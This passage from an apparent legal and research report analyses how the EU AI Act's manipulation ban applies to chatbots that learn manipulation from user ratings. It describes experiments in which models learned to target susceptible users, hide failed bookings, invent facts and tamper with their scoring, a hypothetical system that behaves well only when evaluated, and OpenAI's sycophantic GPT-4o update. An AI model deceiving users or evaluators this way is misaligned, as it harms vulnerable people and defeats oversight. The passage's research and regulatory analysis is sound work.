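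Frequency alone will not always settle whether manipulation is incidental. Suppose a chatbot manipulates people in three conversations out of a thousand. A tester who reads fifty transcripts will probably see nothing. But if the chatbot holds a million conversations a day, it manipulates people in 3,000 of them. The Commission considers the scale of harm when judging whether the harm is significant, but does not say whether scale also affects what counts as incidental.

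"Incidental" seems a fair description if the three cases in a thousand are scattered at random. But if nearly all of them involve users who are in distress or have just expressed a doubt, the chatbot has a tendency that most of its conversations never trigger, and the low overall rate is misleading.

### Precautions as a defence

The Commission returns to precautions in paragraphs 94 to 96, which deal with harm. The Act covers harm that is "reasonably likely". Under paragraph 94, particularly relevant factors are whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the significant harm and whether it took appropriate measures to avoid or reduce the risk. Authorities should judge this objectively, by generally accepted technical and scientific criteria.

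This eases the earlier worry that the ban could discourage testing. Under paragraph 94, a company is judged by what it could have foreseen, so it gains nothing by not testing. The Commission named gamed RLHF as a source of manipulation in February 2025, so a company that has since retrained a chatbot on its users' ratings can hardly call the general risk unforeseeable. It could still argue that nobody could have predicted the particular harm.

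The precautions suggested in paragraph 95 are fairly general. The Commission encourages companies to be open about how a system works and what it cannot do, to give users control, and to comply with other relevant laws and with industry standards for safe and ethical AI. The paragraph also refers to professional diligence, which is probably the most useful precaution against learned manipulation, since it would presumably include testing for the behaviour before release and monitoring for it afterwards. Paragraph 96 covers the outside factors described in the first section.

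The Commission also says that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but it doesn't say in which direction. If nobody can reconstruct why a chatbot gave certain advice, a company might claim that the causal link is unproven. It would be strange for a provider to gain from building a system that nobody can examine, since the Act is meant to be preventive, but the Commission's wording allows either argument.

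The objection to all this is that Article 5(1)(a) does not mention precautions. In 2026 the legislators banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, and that ban refers to providers that have not implemented "reasonable and adequate safety measures", according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. They left point (a) unchanged, so a lawyer for an injured user would naturally conclude that it contains no defence for providers that took precautions.

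Part of the defence follows from the ban's own conditions. If a company's precautions work, serious harm is no longer reasonably likely, so the fourth condition is not met. The defence is harder to justify when the precautions were appropriate but failed, because Article 5 covers harm that a technique "causes" as well as harm that it is reasonably likely to cause. If the chatbot's manipulation caused the man's heart attack, the wording leaves little room for the company to argue that its precautions were appropriate.

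Under consumer law, the Commission's preferred model, a trader's diligence matters for some bans but not others. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a general ban on practices that are contrary to professional diligence and distort consumers' decisions, which resembles the Commission's approach. But the directive also bans misleading practices separately, and in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) the Court held that these are unlawful whether or not the trader was diligent. In that case, a travel agency had advertised exclusive hotel bookings after the hotels assured it that they were exclusive. The claim was false, and the agency's checks were no defence. Under that rule, the company behind the well-being chatbot could not defend the false statement about dizziness by describing its safety tests.

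The Commission applies the incidental exception to the technique, not to the harm. Suppose two companies' chatbots occasionally give the same manipulative advice to the same kind of user, but only one company tested its chatbot carefully. Under paragraph 69, only the other company's chatbot deployed a "purposefully manipulative" technique, although both users read identical words. It is odd for the nature of a technique to depend on how carefully a company tested. The outcome is much easier to understand as negligence, which depends on whether somebody took reasonable care.

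So the Commission in effect turns the ban into a duty of care where manipulation is learned. The best justification is that the alternatives are worse. If precautions never counted, any company offering a conversational system could break the ban through a single bad conversation that it had done everything feasible to prevent, and risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If only a human purpose counted, the ban would hardly cover learned manipulation. A duty of care lies between these, and the word "purposefully" gives it some support in the text, since it suggests that the legislators did not want to punish every manipulative output. It is uncertain whether a court would read that much into one word. It might instead find a breach and reduce the fine, because authorities must already take negligence into account under Article 99(7).

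The Commission is not consistent about how much a company must know. In paragraph 110, on point (b), it discusses a system that disadvantages poorer people because its training data are biased. The Commission does not automatically treat such a system as exploiting their vulnerabilities, but it does treat a provider or deployer as doing so if that company knows of the unlawful discrimination and the likely significant harm and has not corrected the system. This test depends on what the company actually knows, not what it could have foreseen. The difference may be because the paragraph concerns discrimination, but it means that a company could be better off under point (b), even though that point does not contain the word "purposefully".

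### The instruction to read the bans narrowly

In paragraph 57, the Commission writes that authorities should interpret the scope of the Article 5 bans narrowly because breaches interfere most with the freedoms of others and carry the highest fines. Interpreting rules narrowly when they carry heavy fines is a familiar principle. The first reason is puzzling, since serious interference with people's freedom is usually a reason to protect them broadly.

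A company accused over learned manipulation would quote paragraph 57 against paragraph 69. The authority could reply with paragraph 93, where the Commission derives a comprehensive approach to harm from the Act's aim of a high level of protection. Neither paragraph 57 nor paragraph 93 does much to settle whether the ban requires intent. The Guidelines are easiest to reconcile if the Commission means to be narrow about the threshold of harm and the exceptions but not about intent. Paragraph 69 deals expressly with intent under this ban, and paragraph 57, a general remark about all the bans, is a weak reason to ignore it.

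### A system that behaves well only when tested

The most unusual example in paragraph 73 of the Commission's guidelines is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour during the evaluation and resumes it afterwards. The Commission cites a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution by Lehman and colleagues, in which simulated organisms learned to do something similar. It calls this behaviour particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight, and writes that the ban may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely.

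Here the model deceives its evaluator, whereas in the usual case a chatbot deceives its user. The evaluator might be an employee of the provider, an outside expert or an official. Whether the remaining conditions can be met depends on whether deceiving the evaluator can be linked to harm that someone suffers.

The evaluator counts as a person whose behaviour the system can distort. The Commission notes in paragraph 136 that point (a) protects any natural person, not only users or consumers, including outside commercial settings. Good conduct during a test can be misleading information if it conveys that the system will behave the same way later. The distorted decision is the approval of the system, which the evaluator would not have given with a true picture of it. Harm to users is enough, because the article includes harm to "another person". An evaluator who approves a system that then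 talks users into dangerous behaviour has therefore made a distorted decision that leads to significant harm.

Timing is a harder problem, because deception that took place entirely before release belongs to the exempt development phase, and the deceived evaluator is often the person whose approval leads to the release. One can argue that the system is still disposed to deceive when the company releases it, and that Article 5 covers the release of a system that deploys deceptive techniques, whenever it first used them. The case is simpler if evaluation continues after release, as it should when a company updates its product, because the system is then deceiving evaluators while it is on the market.

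The provider may also be both the victim and the party in breach. If its own system fooled it, the provider will argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Paragraph 94 gives that argument some force, but the provider would have to show that its tests were sound by current standards and that it had considered whether the system could tell a test from ordinary use. The Commission has publicly described this behaviour, so the risk is no longer obscure.

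Often an authority will not need to rely on the deception of the evaluator. If the behaviour that the system hides in tests is the manipulation of users, the authority can apply the ban to that manipulation directly, and the test results matter only because the company can no longer cite them as proof of its precautions. The Commission's example is useful when the hidden behaviour is harmful but not manipulative, for instance if the system plainly gives patients a wrong dosage without being prompted. In that case, deceiving the evaluator is the only manipulative or deceptive technique involved.

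### What weight the Guidelines carry

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the bans, but the guidelines do not bind courts or national authorities. Paul, Weiss's briefing *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* expects them to be persuasive to both. There is some early evidence of this among regulators, since the Bundesnetzagentur based its own overview of the bans on the guidelines. The Commission describes its examples as indicative, so the well-being chatbot is not a precedent, and an authority would have to examine a real product on its own facts.

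The Commission's guidelines exist in two versions. The Commission approved the content of a draft on 4 February 2025 but had not yet formally adopted it, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) noted at the time. The second version followed in July 2025. The Commission's download page, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), lists the February approval separately from the 24 language versions of the Guidelines. The July text has the same title and opens with the same account of the Act and its risk categories. The wording and paragraph numbers discussed here come from the February version, so a lawyer should check and cite the July text.

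The Commission has promised to review the Guidelines in light of enforcement, court rulings and new technology, and may amend or withdraw them. In December 2026 it published draft guidelines on the new bans concerning sexual images and child abuse material, with comments open until 8 January 2027. These drafts do not replace the paragraphs on manipulation; according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps comes into force* (2026), they complement the existing Guidelines.

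Guidelines can nevertheless bind the institution that issues them. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act. It may not depart from those rules in an individual case without reasons compatible with principles such as equal treatment. The protection of legitimate expectations, meaning the confidence people may reasonably place in an authority's assurances, can also prevent such a departure. It is less certain how far the ruling extends beyond fines to guidelines that interpret a law, since the Commission cannot change what the law means.

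If the ruling extends that far, it would mainly help companies. The Commission decides some cases itself, through the AI Office, and rules when national authorities disagree about a system. In those cases a company could hold the Commission to the incidental exception and the passages on precautions. An injured user could not use paragraph 69 in the same way to extend the ban beyond Article 5. National authorities are freer, since the Court held in *Expedia* (2012) that a Commission notice on minor competition cases did not bind them.

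National courts are even freer to depart from the guidelines. The Commission considers that the bans have direct effect, so affected people can rely on them in national courts and seek an injunction without waiting for a regulator. A judge in such a case could reject precautions as a defence or require a human purpose, and could refer either question to the Court of Justice.

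## Experiments in which models learned to manipulate users for approval

When a chatbot on the market manipulates someone, its provider can dispute whether the behaviour came from the training text, the ratings, an instruction in the product or the user's own messages. Researchers who train a model themselves can compare it before and after training, so they can show how the ratings changed its behaviour.

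### Training on thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to please users. Before retraining, the model behaved safely in nearly all of their test conversations. A second language model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the model with a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that makes approved replies more probable and disapproved ones less so. This method doesn't need two replies to the same message, as ordinary RLHF does, so it suits the ratings that companies collect from the public. The retrained model then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until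 the ratings stopped rising.

They built four settings, each with a different flaw in what users rewarded.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned | Main difficulty under point (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drinking, theft or violence | The user already wanted to do it |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking | The harm is usually small |
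| Advice on a risky step | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers | Few, because the user was undecided |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views | Agreement may not change any decision |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model, changed in the same way.

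In the first runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people would rather hear a hard truth. The researchers therefore gave most users profiles suggesting independence, and a minority profiles suggesting gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot. Only the minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares, and it persisted when the profiles did not describe anyone as gullible.

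This outcome follows from the reward. A model that treated everybody the same way would lose the approval of either the 98%, by encouraging them, or the 2%, by cautioning them, so it has to tell the two groups apart to please both.

### What the fixes did

The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the model's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly declined, although its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved. Those tests were poor at detecting such behaviour, since the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse on them than the original model.

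They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the manipulation. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A false claim that a flight is booked is a deceptive technique, which in the Commission's view need not be purposeful. A remark about the weather may be true, so an authority would have to show that it was purposefully manipulative, which is harder to prove.

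*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) later reused the therapy and political settings and found that safety training can reduce or increase the harm, depending on how the researchers design the setting. A company therefore could not rely on having done safety training in general and would have to test whether the training worked in its own product.

### Evidence from paid raters

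Most companies first trained their models on feedback from paid raters rather than customers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF, which trains a language model to score well on a model of human approval, makes it mislead people. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. In another, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program. RLHF raised the evaluators' approval but barely improved the answers. On one version of the passage task, evaluators accepted wrong answers 41.0% of the time before RLHF and 65.1% after it. For programs, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

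Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found problems that weaken this evidence. The software had cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model, which scored the answers, never saw the passage, so training could reward only answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the gaming disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluations or repair the other two set-ups.

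Carroll also worked on the experiment with simulated users, and the critics agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They point out that products trained on user ratings have already misled people. The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. But they question how often this happens with paid raters and a properly built set-up. The flawed experiment is still somewhat relevant to chatbots, because many people who rate a reply about their health cannot check it either.

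A model can also learn more about customers than about paid raters. As Williams and colleagues note, a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Customers reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, and the product may store it. A provider that trains on its customers' ratings therefore also risks teaching the chatbot whom to manipulate.

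The Commission's own citation is less direct evidence than either experiment. In paragraph 69, the Commission cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks with deliberately gameable rewards, starting with sycophancy, to see whether the models would go on to tamper with the process that scored them. Some did, but very rarely. The study suggests that mild gaming can lead to worse gaming, but it does not show that ordinary training teaches a chatbot to manipulate its customers.

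### Newer models and other rewards

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The absolute rates were often low. For one model, the share of sales pitches that misdescribed the product rose by 57%, but only from 0.91% to 1.43%. A provider could plausibly call these false pitches incidental, at least if they followed no pattern.

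Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and were rewarded according to how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, the researchers could count invented facts. Against a sceptical juror, the models went from inventing about one fact per case to more than six. This behaviour carried over to settings outside their training, such as selling a house or giving nutrition advice.

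Honest methods such as logical argument also swayed the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable methods, some honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty. An authority could fairly ask a provider that trains models to persuade whether it had tried something similar, since the Commission judges precautions partly by the state of the art.

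Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether claims they had invented were true. The models often accepted these claims as true, and models that had trained for longer were worse at recognising the same claims as invented. The researchers therefore attribute the invented claims partly to deception and partly to hallucination. The exception for incidental hallucination should not cover these claims, because they became more common when training rewarded them.

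### What simulated users can prove

These experiments give good evidence of what a model learns to do, but much weaker evidence of how it affects people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn that studies with simulated people are less valid because researchers don't understand well how human preferences change. They add that such studies are common because access to deployed products is hard to get and experiments that manipulate real people raise ethical problems.

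The largest unknown in the 2024 experiment is how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, which is a good answer as far as learning is concerned. The experiment also simplified real use. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risky step had a good experience and so gave higher ratings, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. Conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to show whether manipulation gets worse over time.

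Most importantly, experiments with simulated users cannot show that a person's judgement was impaired, because no human decision changes when a model playing a user decides to start smoking. An authority would need other evidence for the ban's distortion and harm conditions.

Some of that evidence now comes from studies with people. El and Zou found that participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This shows the persuasion worked on people, but not that deception caused it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative cues and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour change, which correspond roughly to the technique and distortion conditions.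 *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs in everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. But an agent that pursues a hidden incentive has not necessarily learned to manipulate from ratings.

### What it means for a trained system to have an objective

The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues in paragraph 69 to support the point that models learn manipulation from their training data. Carroll and colleagues also propose analysing such behaviour by its incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Franklin and colleagues drew on their paper when they judged a system's purpose by its incentives and intent. Influence is covert to the extent that the person does not know how the system is trying to change them. Harm is the hardest of the four to define, because people disagree about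 which changes in a person are bad.

The Commission may also have taken the word "incidental" from this paper. Carroll and colleagues contrast a system that manipulates "incidentally (e.g. by random chance)" with one that manipulates in a systematic pattern. The Commission does not say where it got the word, but it cites the paper in the same paragraph. This supports reading the exception as covering only sporadic manipulation.

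One can find an incentive by tracing how a reply leads to reward. In the risky-step setting, the user's action led to a good experience, which raised the rating, so training rewarded the model for changing what the user did. This system fits paragraph 82, which covers a system's own objective, as does the sales chatbot that earned its reward from purchases. In the therapy-talk setting, the reply only had to please the user, as in the well-being example, so the "effect" alternative fits better.

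An incentive does not prove that a system responds to it, since training may be too short or may produce some other behaviour. Carroll and colleagues describe testing whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A tester could send a chatbot the same message under two user profiles, one suggestible and one independent. A company could also retrain a copy of the model on ratings that no longer reward flattery. If the flattery disappears, the company has good evidence that the model flattered users to earn approval.

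The model's own explanation is much weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's profile, and it rarely stated a harmful motive. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply. An authority that relied on it would conclude that the chatbot meant to help the user.

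Saying that a trained system has an objective therefore means describing what its behaviour depends on. The system need not have wishes, and Carroll and colleagues stress that attributing intent to a system does not excuse its designers.

### Is learned targeting "purposefully manipulative"?

The targeting in these experiments would probably count as purposefully manipulative under the Commission's definition. The chatbot adjusted its behaviour to signs that a person was easy to influence, and did so because that earned approval, so the targeting is hard to call random. The Commission also gives personalised messages that exploit individual vulnerabilities as an example of a purposefully manipulative technique.

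The chatbot learned to leave out the risks of a step when people were undecided about taking it. For the Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the risks and benefits of each option, and lawful persuasion gives people relevant and accurate information. A provider could argue that the chatbot was only giving each user the tone he preferred, but the omission of risks limits this defence.

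The therapy conversations are a less clear case, because many of those users had already decided what to do. But one sample profile describes a 49-year-old smoker with high blood pressure who asks whether it is too late to quit. Encouraging him to keep smoking would work against a doubt he had just expressed. If a court required a human purpose, these details would not matter, because nobody told the chatbot to target him.

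The results also affect what counts as an appropriate precaution. Good scores on public tests would not be enough, because those tests did not detect the targeting. Inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training is more useful, but Williams and colleagues note that only the company doing the training can do this. An authority would therefore have to ask for those conversations. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about how to measure and detect manipulation by assistants that targets users' vulnerabilities, so a provider can no longer say that nobody is looking for it.

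### Gullibility is not a listed vulnerability

Point (b) does not require a purposeful technique, so it might seem easier to apply. The Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use" of a vulnerability. One of its examples is a chatbot that detects discontent among migrants who happen to use it and pushes them towards extremism. Nobody designed that chatbot to seek out migrants, so learned targeting can count as exploitation.

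The vulnerability must be due to one of the listed causes, but the experiment's users were simply gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The smoker worries about younger colleagues, but at 49 he is neither a child nor one of the older people the Commission describes, whose mental capacity has declined with age. A severe addiction might count as a disability if it amounts to a long-term mental impairment, though the Commission does not mention addiction when it discusses disability.

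The answer could change if the model learned to use a proxy. Suppose that most of the people who reward bad financial advice are over 80, and the chatbot learns to give such advice to anyone who mentions a care home. That cue would closely track age, even though the chatbot never used a date of birth. The Commission accepts that targeting people through such proxies can count, at least for social and economic situations, and gives postcodes as an example. Without such a link, only point (a) could apply, and the word "purposefully" could be an obstacle.

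### The experiment scaled to two million users

Suppose the well-being company has two million users in the EU and, as in the experiment, 2% of them (40,000 people) reward harmful encouragement. The other figures are invented. In a given month, 5% of each group mention a dangerous plan, which is 2,000 of these susceptible users and 98,000 of the others. The chatbot encourages 90% of the 2,000 and 0.1% of the 98,000, or 1,800 and 98 people.

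The company could truthfully report that 99.9% of its users received no harmful encouragement that month. A tester who read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have a 39% chance of finding no cases, while one who looked only at susceptible users with dangerous plans would find a case almost immediately.

Suppose one in twenty of the 1,800 susceptible users whom the chatbot encourages does something he would not otherwise have done, and one in ten of those is seriously hurt. That means 90 distorted decisions and nine serious injuries a month. The company would argue that each user's risk of serious injury is only 0.5%, so harm is not "reasonably likely". An authority would answer that with nine expected injuries a month, it is practically certain that somebody will be hurt.

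The Act does not specify whether to judge the likelihood of harm for each person or across all users. The authority's approach of judging it across all users fits the ban better, because a company places a system on the market for all its users at once. The Commission's well-being example supports this approach, since it depends on what "certain users" can be expected to do. One objection is that nearly any product with enough users will eventually hurt someone, so a popular chatbot could break the ban through rare mistakes. The technique condition has to prevent that. It would not protect the company here, because about 95% of the people its chatbot encouraged came from the 2% who were easiest to influence.

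## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

The users in those experiments were simulated. In April 2025 OpenAI did something similar with real users when it added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal in the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

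OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Bloomberg reported that one user pretended to have an eating disorder, wrote of embracing the dizziness that came with hunger, and asked for affirmations. The education company DeepLearning.AI quotes part of ChatGPT's answer in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*: "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." This is close to the response of the imaginary chatbot that praised a dizzy man for his discipline.

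### How the update got through testing

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update combined the new ratings signal with other changes, such as fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have tested their effect.

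Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of skills and personality generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could have blocked a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse, but also questions about suicide and health. No test tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, discourages it.

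Experienced employees also talked to the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than these impressions and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before any conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

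OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would change how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

### Why training on approval amplifies agreement

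As in the earlier example of flattery and caution, RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider a message in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the model's possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. In their idealised version of RLHF, training raises the share of agreeing replies exactly when

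m(agree) > m(correct)

Here m is the average of e^(k·r) over the replies of that kind which the model gave before training, r is a reply's score from the reward model, and k measures how hard training pushes towards high scores (it is 1/β in the notation of the first section). If p is the share of agreeing replies before training, the share afterwards is

p · m(agree) / (p · m(agree) + (1 − p) · m(correct))

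When training pushes only gently, whether it makes a model more sycophantic depends on whether agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. This helps to explain how a change in the weighting of training signals could make GPT-4o flatter users. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply half a point higher. If the two signals count equally, the honest reply leads by 0.25 points. If user ratings count for 70%, the flattering reply leads by 0.05 points, and training favors flattery.

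Average scores can mislead under stronger training, which can push a model toward rare replies that score very high. Suppose the model agrees with the false belief in 20% of its replies before training, and every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing replies, 90% score 0, but 10% are so charming that they score 4. The agreeing replies score only 0.4 on average, so the reward model seems to favour honesty, even though the highest-scoring replies are ones that agree.

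| Strength of training (k) | m(agree) | m(correct) | Agreeing replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 19% |
| 1 | 6.36 | 2.72 | 37% |
| 2 | 299 | 7.39 | 91% |

Light training makes this model slightly more honest, but heavy training makes it flatter users, because the exponential gives the few charming replies very large weight. A company that checked only the average scores would have expected heavy training to make the model more honest.

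The effect is small if the model almost never agreed before training. If it had agreed in 0.1% of replies rather than 20%, training at k = 1 would raise the share only to about 0.2%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is nearly immune if it is sure of its answer whatever the user thinks. Requests for personal advice probably leave more room for amplification, because they seldom have one answer that a model would give everyone.

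The researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several replies to each question from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more replies, agreement rose on the questions where it had scored higher and fell on the others. Training on preferences therefore produces sycophancy where raters favour agreement, but not in every case.

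Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that confirm it. If this is right, thumbs-up data from customers is riskier than judgments from independent raters.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.85 points at k = 1 would hold agreement at 20%. They proved that this is the smallest correction that works in their model, but they did not test it in training. The method also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a reply endorses someone by its tone or by what it leaves out.

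### What flattering answers do to people

None of this shows that flattery changes what people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that question, from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom most readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

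| Experiment | Participants | Feature varied besides flattery | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | 804 | Warm or machine-like tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute | 801 | Reply presented as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | None | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got the flattering replies with people who got the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7. In the live chat, the differences were about one point for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to repair. In letters to the other person in the dispute, three-quarters of the participants who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read flattering ones.

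Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "honest". Telling participants a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its influence, which supports the European Commission's doubt that such notices are enough. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and the researchers suspect this is part of how they influence people.

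The experiments have limits that matter for the law. Participants reported their intentions after a single session, and the researchers did not check whether they later made up with the other person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the conflicts in the live chat were ambiguous, so that opinions could move, and fairly minor, to avoid distressing people. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people often took a neutral reply as approval.

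### How sycophantic chatbots are now

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 requests and statements. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When the models took a clear position on harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, they approved 47% of the time.

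Long conversations may make this worse. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine and then pushed back, as a user might while an AI agent is working on a task. Asking "are you sure?" changed 4–11% of the answers. Contradicting the models outright changed 15–34% and lowered average accuracy from 60.4% to 54.2%. The reported figures are inconsistent. On average, 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have cut accuracy by about 13 points, not six. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and the test covers only part of what an agent does.

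Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither covers the chatbots on sale at the end of 2026. Users kept complaining about sycophancy after OpenAI withdrew the update. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. One user with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT 5 agreed with everything and made the anxiety worse. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel wrote that systems "rewarded for validation rather than accuracy or care remain largely ungoverned", according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*.

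Researchers don't agree on what to count as sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues count agreement with a false belief, which works only where the truth is known. Cheng and colleagues count approval of the user's conduct, because a chatbot can flatter a user while disagreeing with him, as when it tells a remorseful user that he did what was right for him. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed five common ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of them measures whether people perceive the replies as flattery. They recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", unless a study involves human judges. They also point out that "sycophancy" traditionally implies calculated insincerity for personal gain, and so a human motive. A company's lawyer could similarly argue that "purposefully manipulative" implies a human motive.

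*Designed to Agree* offers a test that would suit an authority better. Agreement proves nothing by itself, since the user may be right, so the tester varies only the answer the user seems to hope for and compares the conclusions, as in the paired tests described earlier. The tester then changes a fact that ought to matter and checks that the answer changes too. A chatbot that always disagrees also fails. The test needs no agreed definition of flattery, and an authority could run it over whole conversations on the product as sold.

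### A technique or a defect?

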